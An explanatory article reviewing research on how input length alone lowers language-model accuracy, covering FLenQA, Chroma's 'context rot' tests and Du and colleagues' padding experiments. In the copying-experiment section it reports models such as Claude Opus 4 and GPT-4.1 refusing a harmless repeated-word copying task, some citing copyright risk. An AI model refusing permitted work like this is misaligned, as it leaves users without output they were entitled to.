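# How Input Length Alone Lowers Language Model Accuracy

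## What does it mean to lose accuracy from input length alone?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question correctly when given only the relevant facts but get it wrong when the same facts appear within a much longer text. This can happen even when the added text never mentions those facts. Researchers have measured this loss of accuracy in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They disagree about how much of it comes from length itself and how much from the content of the added text.

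*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A problem sets x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. Given only the problem, the model correctly answered 146. The researchers then inserted 25,000 blank spaces after the problem and repeated the question at the end. The model copied the equations correctly and worked out that x2 equals 100, but one line after restating that value, it wrote that the value of x2 was missing and concluded that x3 could not be determined without more information.

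A single wrong answer proves little, since models sometimes make mistakes on short inputs too, and Du and colleagues base their case on four larger sets of test questions. In this example, the three equations are the evidence, the part of the input that the answer depends on. The spaces are padding, which lengthens the input but contributes nothing to the answer. The example is useful because little else could have caused the error. The evidence stayed the same, the model found it, and the padding had no content that could mislead.

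### How a model reads its input

A model reads text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three quarters of an English word, so 25,000 tokens of ordinary prose is about 19,000 words. Models split text differently, so lengths in tokens are only roughly comparable between them. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested retrieval of four-digit numbers and found that some models split such a number into five tokens and others into three.

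The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts. Early windows were small because transformers, the design behind most current language models, need memory and computation that grow with the square of the input length. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report that earlier models typically had windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens. The models they tested accepted between 4,000 and 100,000. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) cite windows of one million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and ten million for Llama 4. A model may accept far more tokens than it can use reliably.

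Attention is how a model combines information from different tokens. For the token it is processing, the model gives every token up to that point a score, which is higher where the content seems relevant. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' information. If one token has a weight of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, the result consists mostly of the first token's information. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

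Attention weights sum to one, so any weight on new tokens reduces the weight on the old ones. A head's attention share is the fraction of its weight that falls on the evidence. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) start by assuming that the evidence receives attention in proportion to its size. A 256-token passage would then receive all the weight when it stands alone and one eighth of it in a 2,048-token input. Real heads are more selective. Liu points out that a thousand unrelated tokens with low scores may take very little weight, while a handful of near-copies of the evidence can halve its share.

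A weighted average does not depend on the order of its inputs, so attention alone could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Models therefore use position numbers, which mark where each token stands in the input and let attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Padding between the evidence and the question adds tokens that compete for weight, and it also moves the evidence further from the question, in the example above from a few tokens away to more than 25,000. Du and colleagues separated these two effects by masking the padding, which hides it from attention but keeps its position numbers, and they still recorded a loss of accuracy.

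### Four causes of failure in long inputs

A model that answers wrongly from a long input may not have found the evidence. Retrieval here means finding the evidence and repeating it, as distinct from reasoning with it. (The word also describes systems in which a search engine selects documents before the model reads anything.) In the usual test of retrieval, the "needle in a haystack", researchers hide one sentence in a long, unrelated document and ask about it. This is easy when the question and the sentence share their key words. It is harder in an example that Hong and colleagues take from NoLiMa, a test without such overlap. The question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the document mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to connect the museum with the city before it can recognise the sentence as relevant. A model can also retrieve the evidence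 and still reason wrongly from it, as the failed answer about x3 illustrates.

The evidence may also be in a bad position. In 2023, Liu and colleagues moved the one passage that contained an answer through a list of 10 to 30 passages. Accuracy was often highest when the passage was at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. In the worst case, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages. Other tests have not always shown this pattern. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text, and often did better with evidence in the middle of a long input than at the start. Hong and colleagues saw no notable difference across 11 positions in a simple retrieval task. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) objects to some authors' advice to delete the middle of the input, because this removes the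 answer whenever the evidence is there.

A third possibility is that the added text misleads the model, which can happen even when the addition is very short. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems, in many variations. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence states that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer. Of the problems they solved without an added sentence, the models of the time solved no more than 18% with every version of it. Changing the numbers in the added sentence made little difference, but how much its wording overlapped with the problem did matter.

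Added text can therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on its kind. Neutral padding, such as one repeated sentence or a run of random words, does not resemble the evidence or bear on the question. Competing text resembles the evidence in form or topic, or gives a rival answer. For example, if the question is what writing advice someone received from a college classmate, a sentence about a college professor's advice is competing text. A hard distractor is a whole passage that is on the question's topic but does not contain the answer.

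Finally, accuracy may fall just because the input is long. This effect of length alone is the loss that remains when the model has found the evidence, the evidence is in a favourable position and the padding is neutral. It is difficult to observe in isolation because long inputs usually bring the other causes with them. *Lost in the Middle*, for example, lengthened its inputs with the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer, so each longer input also contained more hard distractors.

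### What a clean test must hold fixed

A test of length alone has to keep the question, the evidence, the position of the evidence and the difficulty of the task the same while the input grows. The measurement itself is simple. In the notation of Dhara and Sheth, Acc(L) is the share of questions that a model answers correctly when the input is L tokens long, and the loss between a shorter and a longer input is

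Δ(L₁, L₂) = Acc(L₁) − Acc(L₂),

with the same questions at both lengths. An average of this kind can conceal a good deal. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which added between 10 and 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words among other kinds of irrelevant text, found that individual answers flip even where overall accuracy holds, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right offset each other. A small loss in accuracy is thus compatible with a large number of changed answers.

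Keeping the evidence fixed requires care. Dhara and Sheth cut out a passage of up to 256 tokens that contains the answer, then put unrelated passages in front of it until the input reaches 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. They discard any unrelated passage that contains the answer. This works well for questions with an answer in a single place. But one of their two question sets, HotpotQA, requires facts from several documents, and a short passage around the answer may leave out another fact that the model needs. Their design therefore ensures that the input contains the answer at every length, but not that it contains all of the evidence.

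Lengthening an input always changes the evidence's position in some sense. As the input grows, evidence kept at the start gets farther from the question, evidence kept next to the question gets farther from the start, and evidence kept at the midpoint gets farther from both. Du and colleagues therefore tested both ends, first with padding between the evidence and the question, and then with padding in front of both. A loss that appears in both arrangements is harder to attribute to distance or position than a loss that appears in only one.

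Long-input benchmarks violate the requirement of constant difficulty most easily. In Graphwalks, a test in which the model must trace connections through a network, a longer input means a larger network, which Hong and colleagues note makes the task harder. Accuracy on such a test could therefore fall even if a model handled every length equally well. The starting difficulty also matters, because very easy questions may hide a loss. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found the drop concentrated on medium and hard problems.

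*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) shows how a mixture of length and difficulty can mislead an analyst. The difficulty of its problems depends on proof depth, roughly the number of deductive steps between the given facts and the conclusion. On the original problems, a statistical model of the results from four language models attributed most of the failures to input length, with a coefficient of −1.48, and almost none to proof depth, with a coefficient of −0.15 that was not statistically significant. (A more negative coefficient means a larger fall in the odds of a correct answer.) When the researchers gave questions of different depths inputs of the same length, both factors mattered, with coefficients of −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth. Some of the effect first attributed to length was apparently due to difficulty.

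A complementary design keeps the length fixed and changes the content. Liu fills the same positions around the same evidence with either neutral padding or competing text, so any difference in accuracy between the two must come from content. This comparison can measure the effect of length only if it also includes the short, unpadded input as a baseline, which Liu's experiment does.

### Where the term "context rot" comes from

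Popular discussion of these failures mostly uses the term context rot, which is older than the Chroma study that popularly gets linked to it. On 18 June 2025 the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted a comment about language models from the forum Hacker News, "They poison their own context. Maybe you can call it context rot," and credited its author, the user Workaccount2, with coining the term. Several accounts instead credit Chroma, a company that sells a search database for AI applications. *P6* (2025), a page from a course on testing language models, attributes the term to Kelly Hong of Chroma, and Liu's paper likewise credits Hong and colleagues with naming the phenomenon. Their study came almost four weeks after Willison's post, when the Hacker News user kellyhongsn (2025), who works on research at Chroma, posted it on the forum on 14 July.

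The comment described more than an effect of length. The commenter especially blamed inputs that fill up with distractions and dead ends, and added that Gemini 2.5 declined somewhat at around 100,000 tokens even when the context was good. On 29 June Willison applied the term to four patterns that the writer Drew Breunig had described. In context poisoning, an error enters the input and the model keeps referring back to it. In context distraction, a very long input draws the model away from what it learned in training. In context confusion, the model uses superfluous material in its answer, and in context clash, pieces of the input conflict. Only distraction is defined by length, and none of the four requires that the evidence stay the same.

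Chroma's study used the name for a narrower question. Hong and colleagues chose simple tasks and tried to vary only the length of the input. The project grew out of observations that coding agents (models that carry out multi-step programming tasks) repeated mistakes and lost track of critical information as they worked, according to a background page also titled *Context Rot*. Commenters under kellyhongsn's post pointed out that Chroma benefits if developers keep material in a database instead of putting it all in the input. That is a reason to read the conclusions with some care, though the company also released the code so that others could repeat the tests.

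"Context rot" is still used in both a broad and a narrow sense, so it is safest as a name for any loss of reliability as inputs grow, whatever the cause. Product Talk's *Context Rot* treats the position effect in *Lost in the Middle* as the first evidence of it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to models that search for information over many steps and give up, or offer uncertain, incorrect answers, long before the context window is full. But a search accumulates new findings and false leads, so the evidence and the competing text change along with the length, and the failure cannot be attributed to length alone.

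## What happens when the task stays the same and only the input grows?

Two studies tried to keep a task constant and lengthen only the input around it. A 2024 study stretched short logic puzzles to 3,000 tokens. Chroma's July 2025 study tested 18 models on retrieval, conversation and copying, at lengths up to the limits of their context windows. Because the puzzles test reasoning and most of Chroma's tests involve retrieval, a result from one study may not apply to the other.

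### One puzzle at five lengths

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) objected that earlier tests of long inputs changed the task along with the length. Their dataset, FLenQA (Flexible Length Question Answering), keeps each question and its evidence word for word and lengthens only the surrounding text.

In one item, Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, and Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. The question is whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. The answer is True, and a model needs both facts to reach it. The names come from a random generator, so the model can't rely on what it learned in training.

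To make the input read more like ordinary prose, the researchers had GPT-4 expand each fact into a paragraph without adding information, then checked the results by hand. For instance, GPT-4 wrote in the paragraph about Samantha that she has had fewer birthdays than Julie. These key paragraphs average 125 tokens, and two of them with a question come to about 240. The longest version adds about 2,750 tokens of padding around the same two paragraphs, so padding makes up more than 90% of the input.

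FLenQA has 100 items of this kind and 100 for each of two other tasks. In one of these, Ethan Washington is in John's living room, John's living room has a marble floor, and the question is whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. The other is a simplified version of an older test called Ruletaker, and it adds a rule to the two facts. For example, Erin is furry, Erin is good, and anyone who is both big and good is tall. The question is whether it follows that Erin is tall, and it doesn't, because no fact establishes that Erin is big. The difficulty of items like this one isn't perfectly constant, because a longer input has more text where the missing fact could have appeared. Half of the answers in each task are True and half are False, so guessing would score 50%.

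The researchers extended every item to roughly 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, using three kinds of padding. Duplicate padding repeats the two key paragraphs in alternation. Similar padding uses paragraphs from other items in the same task, excluding any that mention the same people or things, so it resembles the evidence without contradicting it. Book padding is a continuous passage from a collection of books, so it is close to neutral. With the similar and book padding, the researchers also varied where the key paragraphs appeared, placing them together at the beginning, middle or end of the text, or apart at random points.

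### How far accuracy fell

Levy and colleagues tested five models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B. Most of the models found the unpadded items easy. GPT-4 answered 98% to 100% correctly, depending on the task, while GPT-3.5, the weakest, answered 74% to 81% correctly. Average accuracy across the models fell from 0.92 on the shortest inputs to 0.68 at 3,000 tokens, a loss Δ(250, 3000) of 0.24. Random guessing would score 0.50, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing, at a length far below their context limits.

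This headline result comes from inputs with the two key paragraphs at random points. The paragraphs are adjacent in the shortest version, but the gap between them grows with the padding, and by 3,000 tokens they may be more than a thousand tokens apart. The loss in accuracy could therefore come from the length of the input or from the distance between the paragraphs. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of this distance.

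The other placements are a cleaner test because they keep the facts together. Most models did better with them, often best when the key paragraphs came last, though some did worse when the paragraphs were in the middle. Accuracy still dropped markedly beyond 500 tokens wherever the paragraphs were placed. The reported averages combine all three tasks, although evidence at the end of the text is next to the question in two of them and far from the claim in Ruletaker, where the prompt states the claim before the facts.

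Duplicate padding rules out the most alternative explanations for a loss of accuracy. At 3,000 tokens the input holds about a dozen copies of each key paragraph, so the model has nothing to search for and no irrelevant text to ignore, and a copy of each fact is always near the end. Levy and colleagues expected no loss, but they report that accuracy fell with length in all five models, although in their chart caption they claim a loss only for "some models". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy than they did with irrelevant padding.

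This result is FLenQA's best evidence for an effect of length alone, because neither position nor misleading content can easily explain it. It also suggests that irrelevant text lowers accuracy somewhat further, at least for the two GPT models. However, repeating the same two paragraphs a dozen times makes the input unusual, which may itself cause errors. Du and colleagues' tests with blank spaces and masking avoid that problem.

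In most models, book padding lowered accuracy more than similar padding did. Levy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because book passages look nothing like the evidence and should be easier to ignore. Part of the reason may be that the similar padding shared no names with the evidence, so a model could rule it out by the names alone. That would explain why similar padding did so little extra harm, but not why book padding did more.

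### How the answers went wrong

Four kinds of faulty reply became more common as the inputs grew. Some models gave neither of the two permitted answers, and often wrote that the text did not contain enough information. Levy and colleagues count such replies as errors, so they make up part of the measured loss in accuracy. Some models also answered "false" more often, even though half of the correct answers are "true". Both patterns could occur if a model treats facts in its input as missing, as in the failed answer about x3.

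The other two appeared when the researchers used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. On longer inputs, many models gave the answer before the reasoning, and the odds of an error were about 3.6 times as high in those replies. A language model writes one token after another, so reasoning that follows the answer cannot improve it. Models also left key facts out of their reasoning more often, and the odds of an error were about 3.1 times as high when they did.

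Levy and colleagues detected omissions by searching each reply for the exact wording of the two key sentences, and a manual check of 100 replies supported the method. FLenQA is a reasoning test, but a model that omits one of the two facts may have failed to retrieve it, and even a perfect reasoner would then get the answer wrong. We can't tell from the odds ratios how often this happened, because length made both errors and omissions more common, so the two would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other.

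Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy in most models, but by about the same amount at every length, so accuracy still fell as the input grew. With GPT-4, the benefit increased with input length. With Gemini Pro, the prompting raised accuracy on short inputs but lowered it on long ones.

Levy and colleagues also questioned the common practice of using next-word prediction to show that a model uses its whole context window. They gave the models the same texts without the questions and asked for the next word. Predictions improved as the texts grew longer, while accuracy on the reasoning questions fell, and the correlation between the two was −0.95 (p = 0.01). Gemini Pro is missing from this comparison because it returned empty replies.

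The p-value of 0.01 is about what a correlation of this size would have with only five data points, presumably one for each length. Any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions over five lengths will correlate almost as strongly, so the correlation is less remarkable than it looks. The result is good evidence that a next-word prediction score cannot replace a reasoning test, but it does not imply that better prediction makes reasoning worse.

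### FLenQA on later models

*Eureka* (2024) reports results on the same test for nine newer models, which were among the leading models of that year. All nine lost accuracy as the input grew. The smallest loss was 7.2%, for Llama 3.1 405B, and the largest was 30.7%, for Mistral Large. GPT-4o lost 8.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 19.8%. The main causes were failure to retrieve the right facts and faulty reasoning in combining them.

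*Eureka* also indicates how much scattering the facts lowers accuracy. At 3,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 96% when both key paragraphs came first and 77% when they were at random points. The length was the same, so the 19-point difference must come from the arrangement. For this model at least, most of the difficulty in the scattered condition had little to do with length.

By 2025 the original puzzles had become easy for reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text before they answer. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 82.0% on the 3,000-token items, and Phi-4-reasoning, a version with further training in reasoning, scored 97.7%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96.8%, and its GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 90.8%. Scattering the facts no longer affected the reasoning models. Accuracy still declined somewhat with length in every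 model, but scores this high on two-fact, 3,000-token puzzles leave little room to measure a loss.

### One sentence hidden in a long text

Hong and colleagues extended their tests to each model's full context window. They tested 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they did not use every model in every experiment. Four of the experiments are versions of the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the surrounding text is either essays by the investor Paul Graham or scientific papers. The researchers tested every combination of needle and text at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions, which took 194,480 model calls. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, using instructions the researchers had revised until its grades matched those of human graders on more than 99% of a sample of about 500.

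The report shows most of its accuracies as curves and gives few exact numbers, so it is better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. Chroma's commercial interest in the outcome is another reason to check what each experiment changed besides length.

The first of these experiments varied how closely the hidden sentence matched the question. For the essays, the question was the one about a college classmate's writing advice, and the researchers wrote eight sentences that answered it in more or less similar words. They measured the match with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, or vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

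cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Averaged over five embedding models, the sentences for the essays ranged from 0.445 to 0.775, and those for the papers from 0.521 to 0.829. The researchers also searched the surrounding text to make sure that it did not contain another answer.

On short inputs, the stronger models did well even with the sentences least similar to the question. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for those sentences than for close matches. Hong and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the pairing cannot explain the fall, since the models handled the same question and sentence at short lengths. This argument is correct but incomplete, because difficulty and length clearly interact. A weak match has almost no effect on accuracy in a short text but lowers it considerably in a long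 one. The result also applies only to retrieval.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether a sentence is harder to find when it is on the same topic as the text around it. They placed sentences about writing advice and sentences about search technology in both essays and scientific papers. In the essays, models found the search technology sentences much more easily than the writing advice sentences, which were closer to the essays' topic. In the papers, there was hardly any difference, even though the two sets of sentences differed more in their similarity to the surrounding text (0.654 against 0.394, compared with 0.529 against 0.368 in the essays). The researchers conclude that two topics are too few to establish a general rule.

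The mismatch may be due to a difference between the two sets of sentences. The sentences about search technology matched their question somewhat more closely, which the previous experiment showed to be an advantage. They also stood out in the essays but blended into the papers, where blending in could have cancelled out the advantage of the closer match. The experiment can't confirm this, because each set of sentences came with its own question.

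The strongest models appeared to perform about equally well at all lengths when the evidence was about search technology and the padding was essays, but Hong and colleagues note that this stability did not recur in other combinations. For the best models of mid-2025, then, a longer text did not always make a simple retrieval task noticeably harder. The padding's unrelated topic is not enough to explain the stability, because writing advice hidden in scientific papers was almost as unrelated and performance there was not stable.

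### Rival sentences and shuffled text

To test the effect of competing text, Hong and colleagues chose a hidden sentence that models usually found easily, which said that the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week. They then added either one or four sentences that nearly answer the question. One of the four gives the classmate's worst advice, another gives the best advice from a classmate in high school, and another gives advice that the narrator once considered the best "but not anymore".

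One rival sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The drop was larger in longer inputs even though the number of rival sentences stayed the same, so the longer text must have made the rivals more damaging. Among the rivals, the high-school sentence lowered accuracy the most when the surrounding text consisted of scientific papers.

The model families failed in different ways, which an accuracy score does not show. Claude models, especially Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, tended to reply that they could not find an answer. GPT models most often gave a confident answer taken from one of the rival sentences. Both count as failures, but a user can more easily notice an admission of uncertainty than a plausible wrong answer.

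Hong and colleagues then changed only the order of the surrounding text, comparing the original essays and papers with versions in which all the sentences were shuffled at random. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text, though the researchers describe the improvement as slight on their background page. They had expected the hidden sentence to stand out more in the coherent version, where it interrupts an argument.

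Both versions have the same sentences and the same length, so even a slight difference between them shows that the number of tokens is not the only thing that determines the loss. Similarly, in FLenQA, continuous book passages lowered accuracy more than a series of unconnected paragraphs did. The agreement is suggestive at best, because the paddings in FLenQA also differed in subject and style, and the Chroma experiment tested retrieval. Neither study explains why coherent prose should be worse.

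### Long conversations

The most realistic of Chroma's tests uses questions from *LongMemEval* (2024), a benchmark that requires chat assistants to answer from a long history of conversations. Hong and colleagues removed 38 ambiguous or unanswerable questions and kept 306. They asked each one twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens.

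Every model did better with the short version. In one example, the user asks how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. The answer is six, or seven if the last day is included. The full history contained both dates, but Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it did not. Replies like this were the main reason the Claude models showed the largest gap between the two versions. Letting models reason before answering raised their scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

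This comparison is better evidence of how much a long history lowers accuracy in practice than of the effect of length alone. The full history contains passages that look relevant but are not, so the amount of competing text grows with the length. The model also has to find the two dates before it can count the days between them, and we cannot tell from the score which step failed. Because the test uses only two lengths, it also cannot show where the decline begins. Chroma's customers can still use the result to decide whether to give a model everything or select the relevant parts first.

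*LongMemEval* reported in 2024 that GPT-4o scored 87.0% on the benchmark when it received only the conversations with the evidence, and 60.6% when it received the full history. Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.4% and 33.4%.

Later models handle the same histories much better. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) reports 89.2% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro with full histories averaging 105,000 tokens, slightly more than GPT-4o achieved from the evidence alone. The paper gives evidence-only scores for other models but not for Gemini, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remains. Hong and colleagues did find a gap for the Gemini family on their own cleaned set of questions.

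### Copying repeated words

In Chroma's last experiment, the model has to reproduce exactly a sequence such as "apple apple apple" with a single "apples" somewhere in it, a task that requires no search or reasoning. Hong and colleagues used seven pairs of words and 12 lengths from 25 to 10,000 words, and varied the position of the odd word. They scored the copies by normalised Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the copy into the original, relative to the length of the text.

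Every model copied less accurately as the sequence grew longer. Models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the beginning. On longer sequences, many repeated the common word until they reached their output limit, and others produced unrelated text. Partway through a sequence of 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B repeatedly wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Accuracy did not always decline steadily. GPT-4 Turbo wrote too many words for sequences of 50 to 250 words, close to the right number at 500, and too few beyond that.

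Some models sometimes refused the task. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the sequences, sometimes citing the risk of reproducing copyrighted material, and GPT-4.1 declined 2.55%, typically from around 2,500 words. Hong and colleagues left these cases out of the scores and dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo entirely because a content filter had stopped 60.29% of its outputs. FLenQA, by contrast, counts a non-answer as an error. GPT-4.1 refused mostly long sequences, so leaving out its refusals probably makes its accuracy appear to fall less than it would under FLenQA's rule.

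Models also ranked differently from one test to another. In the talk that *P6* annotates, Kelly Hong said that Claude Sonnet 4 did best at copying repeated words and GPT-4.1 did best at finding hidden sentences. A single score for performance on long inputs would hide such differences. The copying test was run with reasoning off or at its minimum setting, so its ranking is weak evidence about models that reason at length first.

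The copying experiment has a basic weakness as a test of input length, because a model given 10,000 words to copy must also write 10,000 words. Writing more creates more chances for error, but that alone would not lower the score, which is relative to length. A model that miscopied one character in every thousand would score about the same at all lengths. The decline therefore means that something gets worse as the sequence grows. But the model may just be getting worse at keeping count of identical words, since the 400th "apple" looks the same as the 4,000th.

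Two 2026 studies support this suspicion. *Copying Under Repetition* found that leading models copied random strings accurately but failed on repetitive ones. When Qwen3.5 had to copy 300 identical characters, it wrote too many in one case, too few in another and nothing in a third. Chroma observed the same kinds of mistakes, and 300 characters is short compared with current context windows.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that every model became less accurate as the input grew. Its tests included strings made of two symbols and the conversion of Python lists with 200 to 500 entries. In a separate comparison, accuracy also fell as the strings contained more repeated parts. Length therefore appears to make copying harder on its own, but Chroma's experiment doesn't show by how much because it didn't include copying varied text of the same length.

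## Does accuracy fall even when the model can recite every relevant fact?

When a model leaves a key fact out of its reasoning, as models often did in FLenQA, it may never have found that fact. In October 2025, Du and colleagues tried to rule this out by having models repeat the evidence word for word. Two small open models could usually do so, yet they answered far fewer questions correctly as the padding grew. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the padding with blank spaces, and when they hid it from the models. Liu disputes the interpretation of the last result because hiding the padding may itself lower accuracy.

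### Four tasks that make retrieval easy

Each input begins with the evidence in one unbroken piece, followed by the padding and then the question. A long chat has this form when a user explains a problem early and asks about it much later. Du and colleagues put the evidence at the start because *Lost in the Middle* suggested that models retrieve information most easily from there.

They built four tasks in this form. VarSum (variable summation) lists the values of 50 integer variables and asks for the sum of three of them. GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic problems. Its evidence includes the problem and some written reasoning steps, so the model may have less to work out than usual. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general and specialist knowledge. Its evidence is the question, and the four options come after the padding. HumanEval asks for short Python programs. Its evidence is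 a function definition with a description of what the function should do, and the instruction comes after the padding.

The researchers measured retrieval by telling the model to copy the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference from the original scored zero, which is stricter than necessary for testing whether the model found the evidence. Mistral, one of the two open models, exactly copied 81.5% of the HumanEval problems without padding and 96.3% with 7,500 tokens of padding. Padding is very unlikely to have made the problems easier to find, so the model must have found some of the problems in the short inputs but altered the text as it copied.

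The recitation test is also too lenient. Du and colleagues asked models to recite the evidence in one run and solve the problem in another, so a good recitation score shows that a model can retrieve the evidence on request, but not that it did so when it answered the question. Copying is also easier than most uses of a text, because each copied word helps the model find the next one. A model that could copy an MMLU question perfectly might still fail to take it in when answering, because it had to name the correct option straight away, without writing out any of the question from thousands of tokens back.

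### Essays between the evidence and the question

The first experiment used Paul Graham's essays as padding, as Chroma had done. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two open models that are small by current standards, with about 8 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Llama accepts up to 128,000 tokens and Mistral up to 32,000.

The clearest results in Du and colleagues' paper are Llama's on MMLU. With 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 questions exactly, as many as it did without padding, but its accuracy fell 24.2 percentage points, from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so Llama's lead over guessing shrank from 38 points to 14. Even if all 30 questions it failed to copy had changed from right to wrong, they would account for only 3 of the 24 points. Accuracy had already fallen by 21.4 points at 7,500 tokens.

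Mistral shows the same pattern at moderate lengths. With 15,000 tokens of padding, it copied the MMLU questions slightly better than it did without padding, but its accuracy was 16.9 points lower. At 30,000 tokens, near the end of its context window, its copying also fell, from 97.4% of the questions to 68.5%, so that result isn't evidence that accuracy drops despite perfect retrieval.

The largest losses came from VarSum. Llama's accuracy fell from 96% without padding to 37% at 7,500 tokens and 11% at 30,000. Mistral's fell from 68% to 2%, although it still copied 99% of the lists exactly. However, VarSum separates retrieval from reasoning less well than these scores suggest, because a model can copy the list by going through it in order, but to solve the problem it has to pick out three variables from among 47 others that look much like them. Picking the wrong one is a retrieval failure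 that the recitation test would not detect.

On HumanEval, Llama's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 9.7% at 30,000 tokens, while the share of problems it copied exactly fell from 100% to 89.2%. Mistral solved 34.8% of the problems without padding and none at 30,000 tokens, though it could still copy 91% of them. A score of zero suggests a more drastic failure than slightly worse programming, such as replies that contain no usable program, but we can't confirm this because Du and colleagues do not break down the errors.

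Retrieval failures could explain nearly all of Llama's accuracy loss on GSM8K. Its accuracy fell by 5.4, 9.0 and 12.3 points at the three padded lengths, while its recitation score fell by 6.9, 8.2 and 10.1 points. Mistral's accuracy fell much further than its recitation score. At 30,000 tokens, the drops were 34.2 and 10.7 points. Mistral also regained much of its accuracy when it copied the evidence into a new, short prompt and solved the problem from that, so its copies were usually good enough to solve the problems.

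The abstract by Du and colleagues reports losses of 13.9% to 85%, a range that makes the effect look larger and more uniform than the detailed results do. The 85% is Llama's loss on VarSum at 30,000 tokens, and VarSum is the task in which recitation is the weakest evidence of retrieval. The 13.9% matches Mistral's loss on MMLU at 7,500 tokens, but all three of Llama's losses on GSM8K were smaller.

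### Blank spaces instead of essays

An essay might distract a model even if the model can copy the evidence, so Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with blank spaces instead, as in the example about x3.

Replacing the essays with blank spaces helped more on some tasks than on others. At 7,500 tokens, Llama lost 59 points on VarSum with essays and 8 with blank spaces, so most of the loss at that length came from the content of the essays. On MMLU, it lost 21.4 points with essays and 15.9 with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, that gap narrowed to 24.2 points with essays and 20.2 with blank spaces.

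To separate the effect of length from that of the distance between the evidence and the question, the researchers also put the blank spaces before both. With 30,000 blank tokens, this reduced Llama's accuracy drop on VarSum from 48 points to 20 and Mistral's on GSM8K from 30 points to 7.9. Distance apparently accounts for much of the drop in those two cases. Llama's drop on MMLU hardly changed, from 20.2 points to 19.4, so distance can't be the main cause there.

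Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Mistral's accuracy on unpadded GSM8K problems should be about the same in every experiment, but it ranged from 64.2% to 70.6%. With blank spaces in front, Mistral lost 7 points on VarSum at 15,000 tokens, gained 3 at 18,750 and lost 17 at 30,000. The MMLU results with the same padding are steadier, as the loss grew or stayed the same at each of the seven lengths in both models.

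### Larger commercial models

Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a version of Claude, using blank spaces as padding between the evidence and the question. Most of the losses were smaller. GPT-4o and Gemini solved every VarSum problem at every length, so that task was too easy to reveal a loss. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval, although it lost 11.0 on HumanEval at 7,500 tokens. On GSM8K, Gemini scored 6.2 to 8.6 points higher with padding than without it at all three lengths.

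The major exception was Claude on MMLU, where accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so many of Claude's replies probably did not name an option. Chroma found that Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer. If that happened here, the drop reflects how Claude responds to a long blank stretch more than how well it reasons.

The published figures for Claude also contain errors. Du and colleagues name Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their text but label the results Claude 3.5. Claude's VarSum and HumanEval figures are identical, with 90.2% accuracy on the unpadded problems and losses of 0.6, 5.4 and 4.8 points. They probably belong to HumanEval, which has 164 problems, because 148 correct answers would give 90.2%. Every other VarSum score in the study is a whole number. Claude's real VarSum results are therefore unknown. In a smaller error, Du and colleagues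 write that Gemini's 8.6-point gain on GSM8K came at 30,000 tokens, when it came at 15,000.

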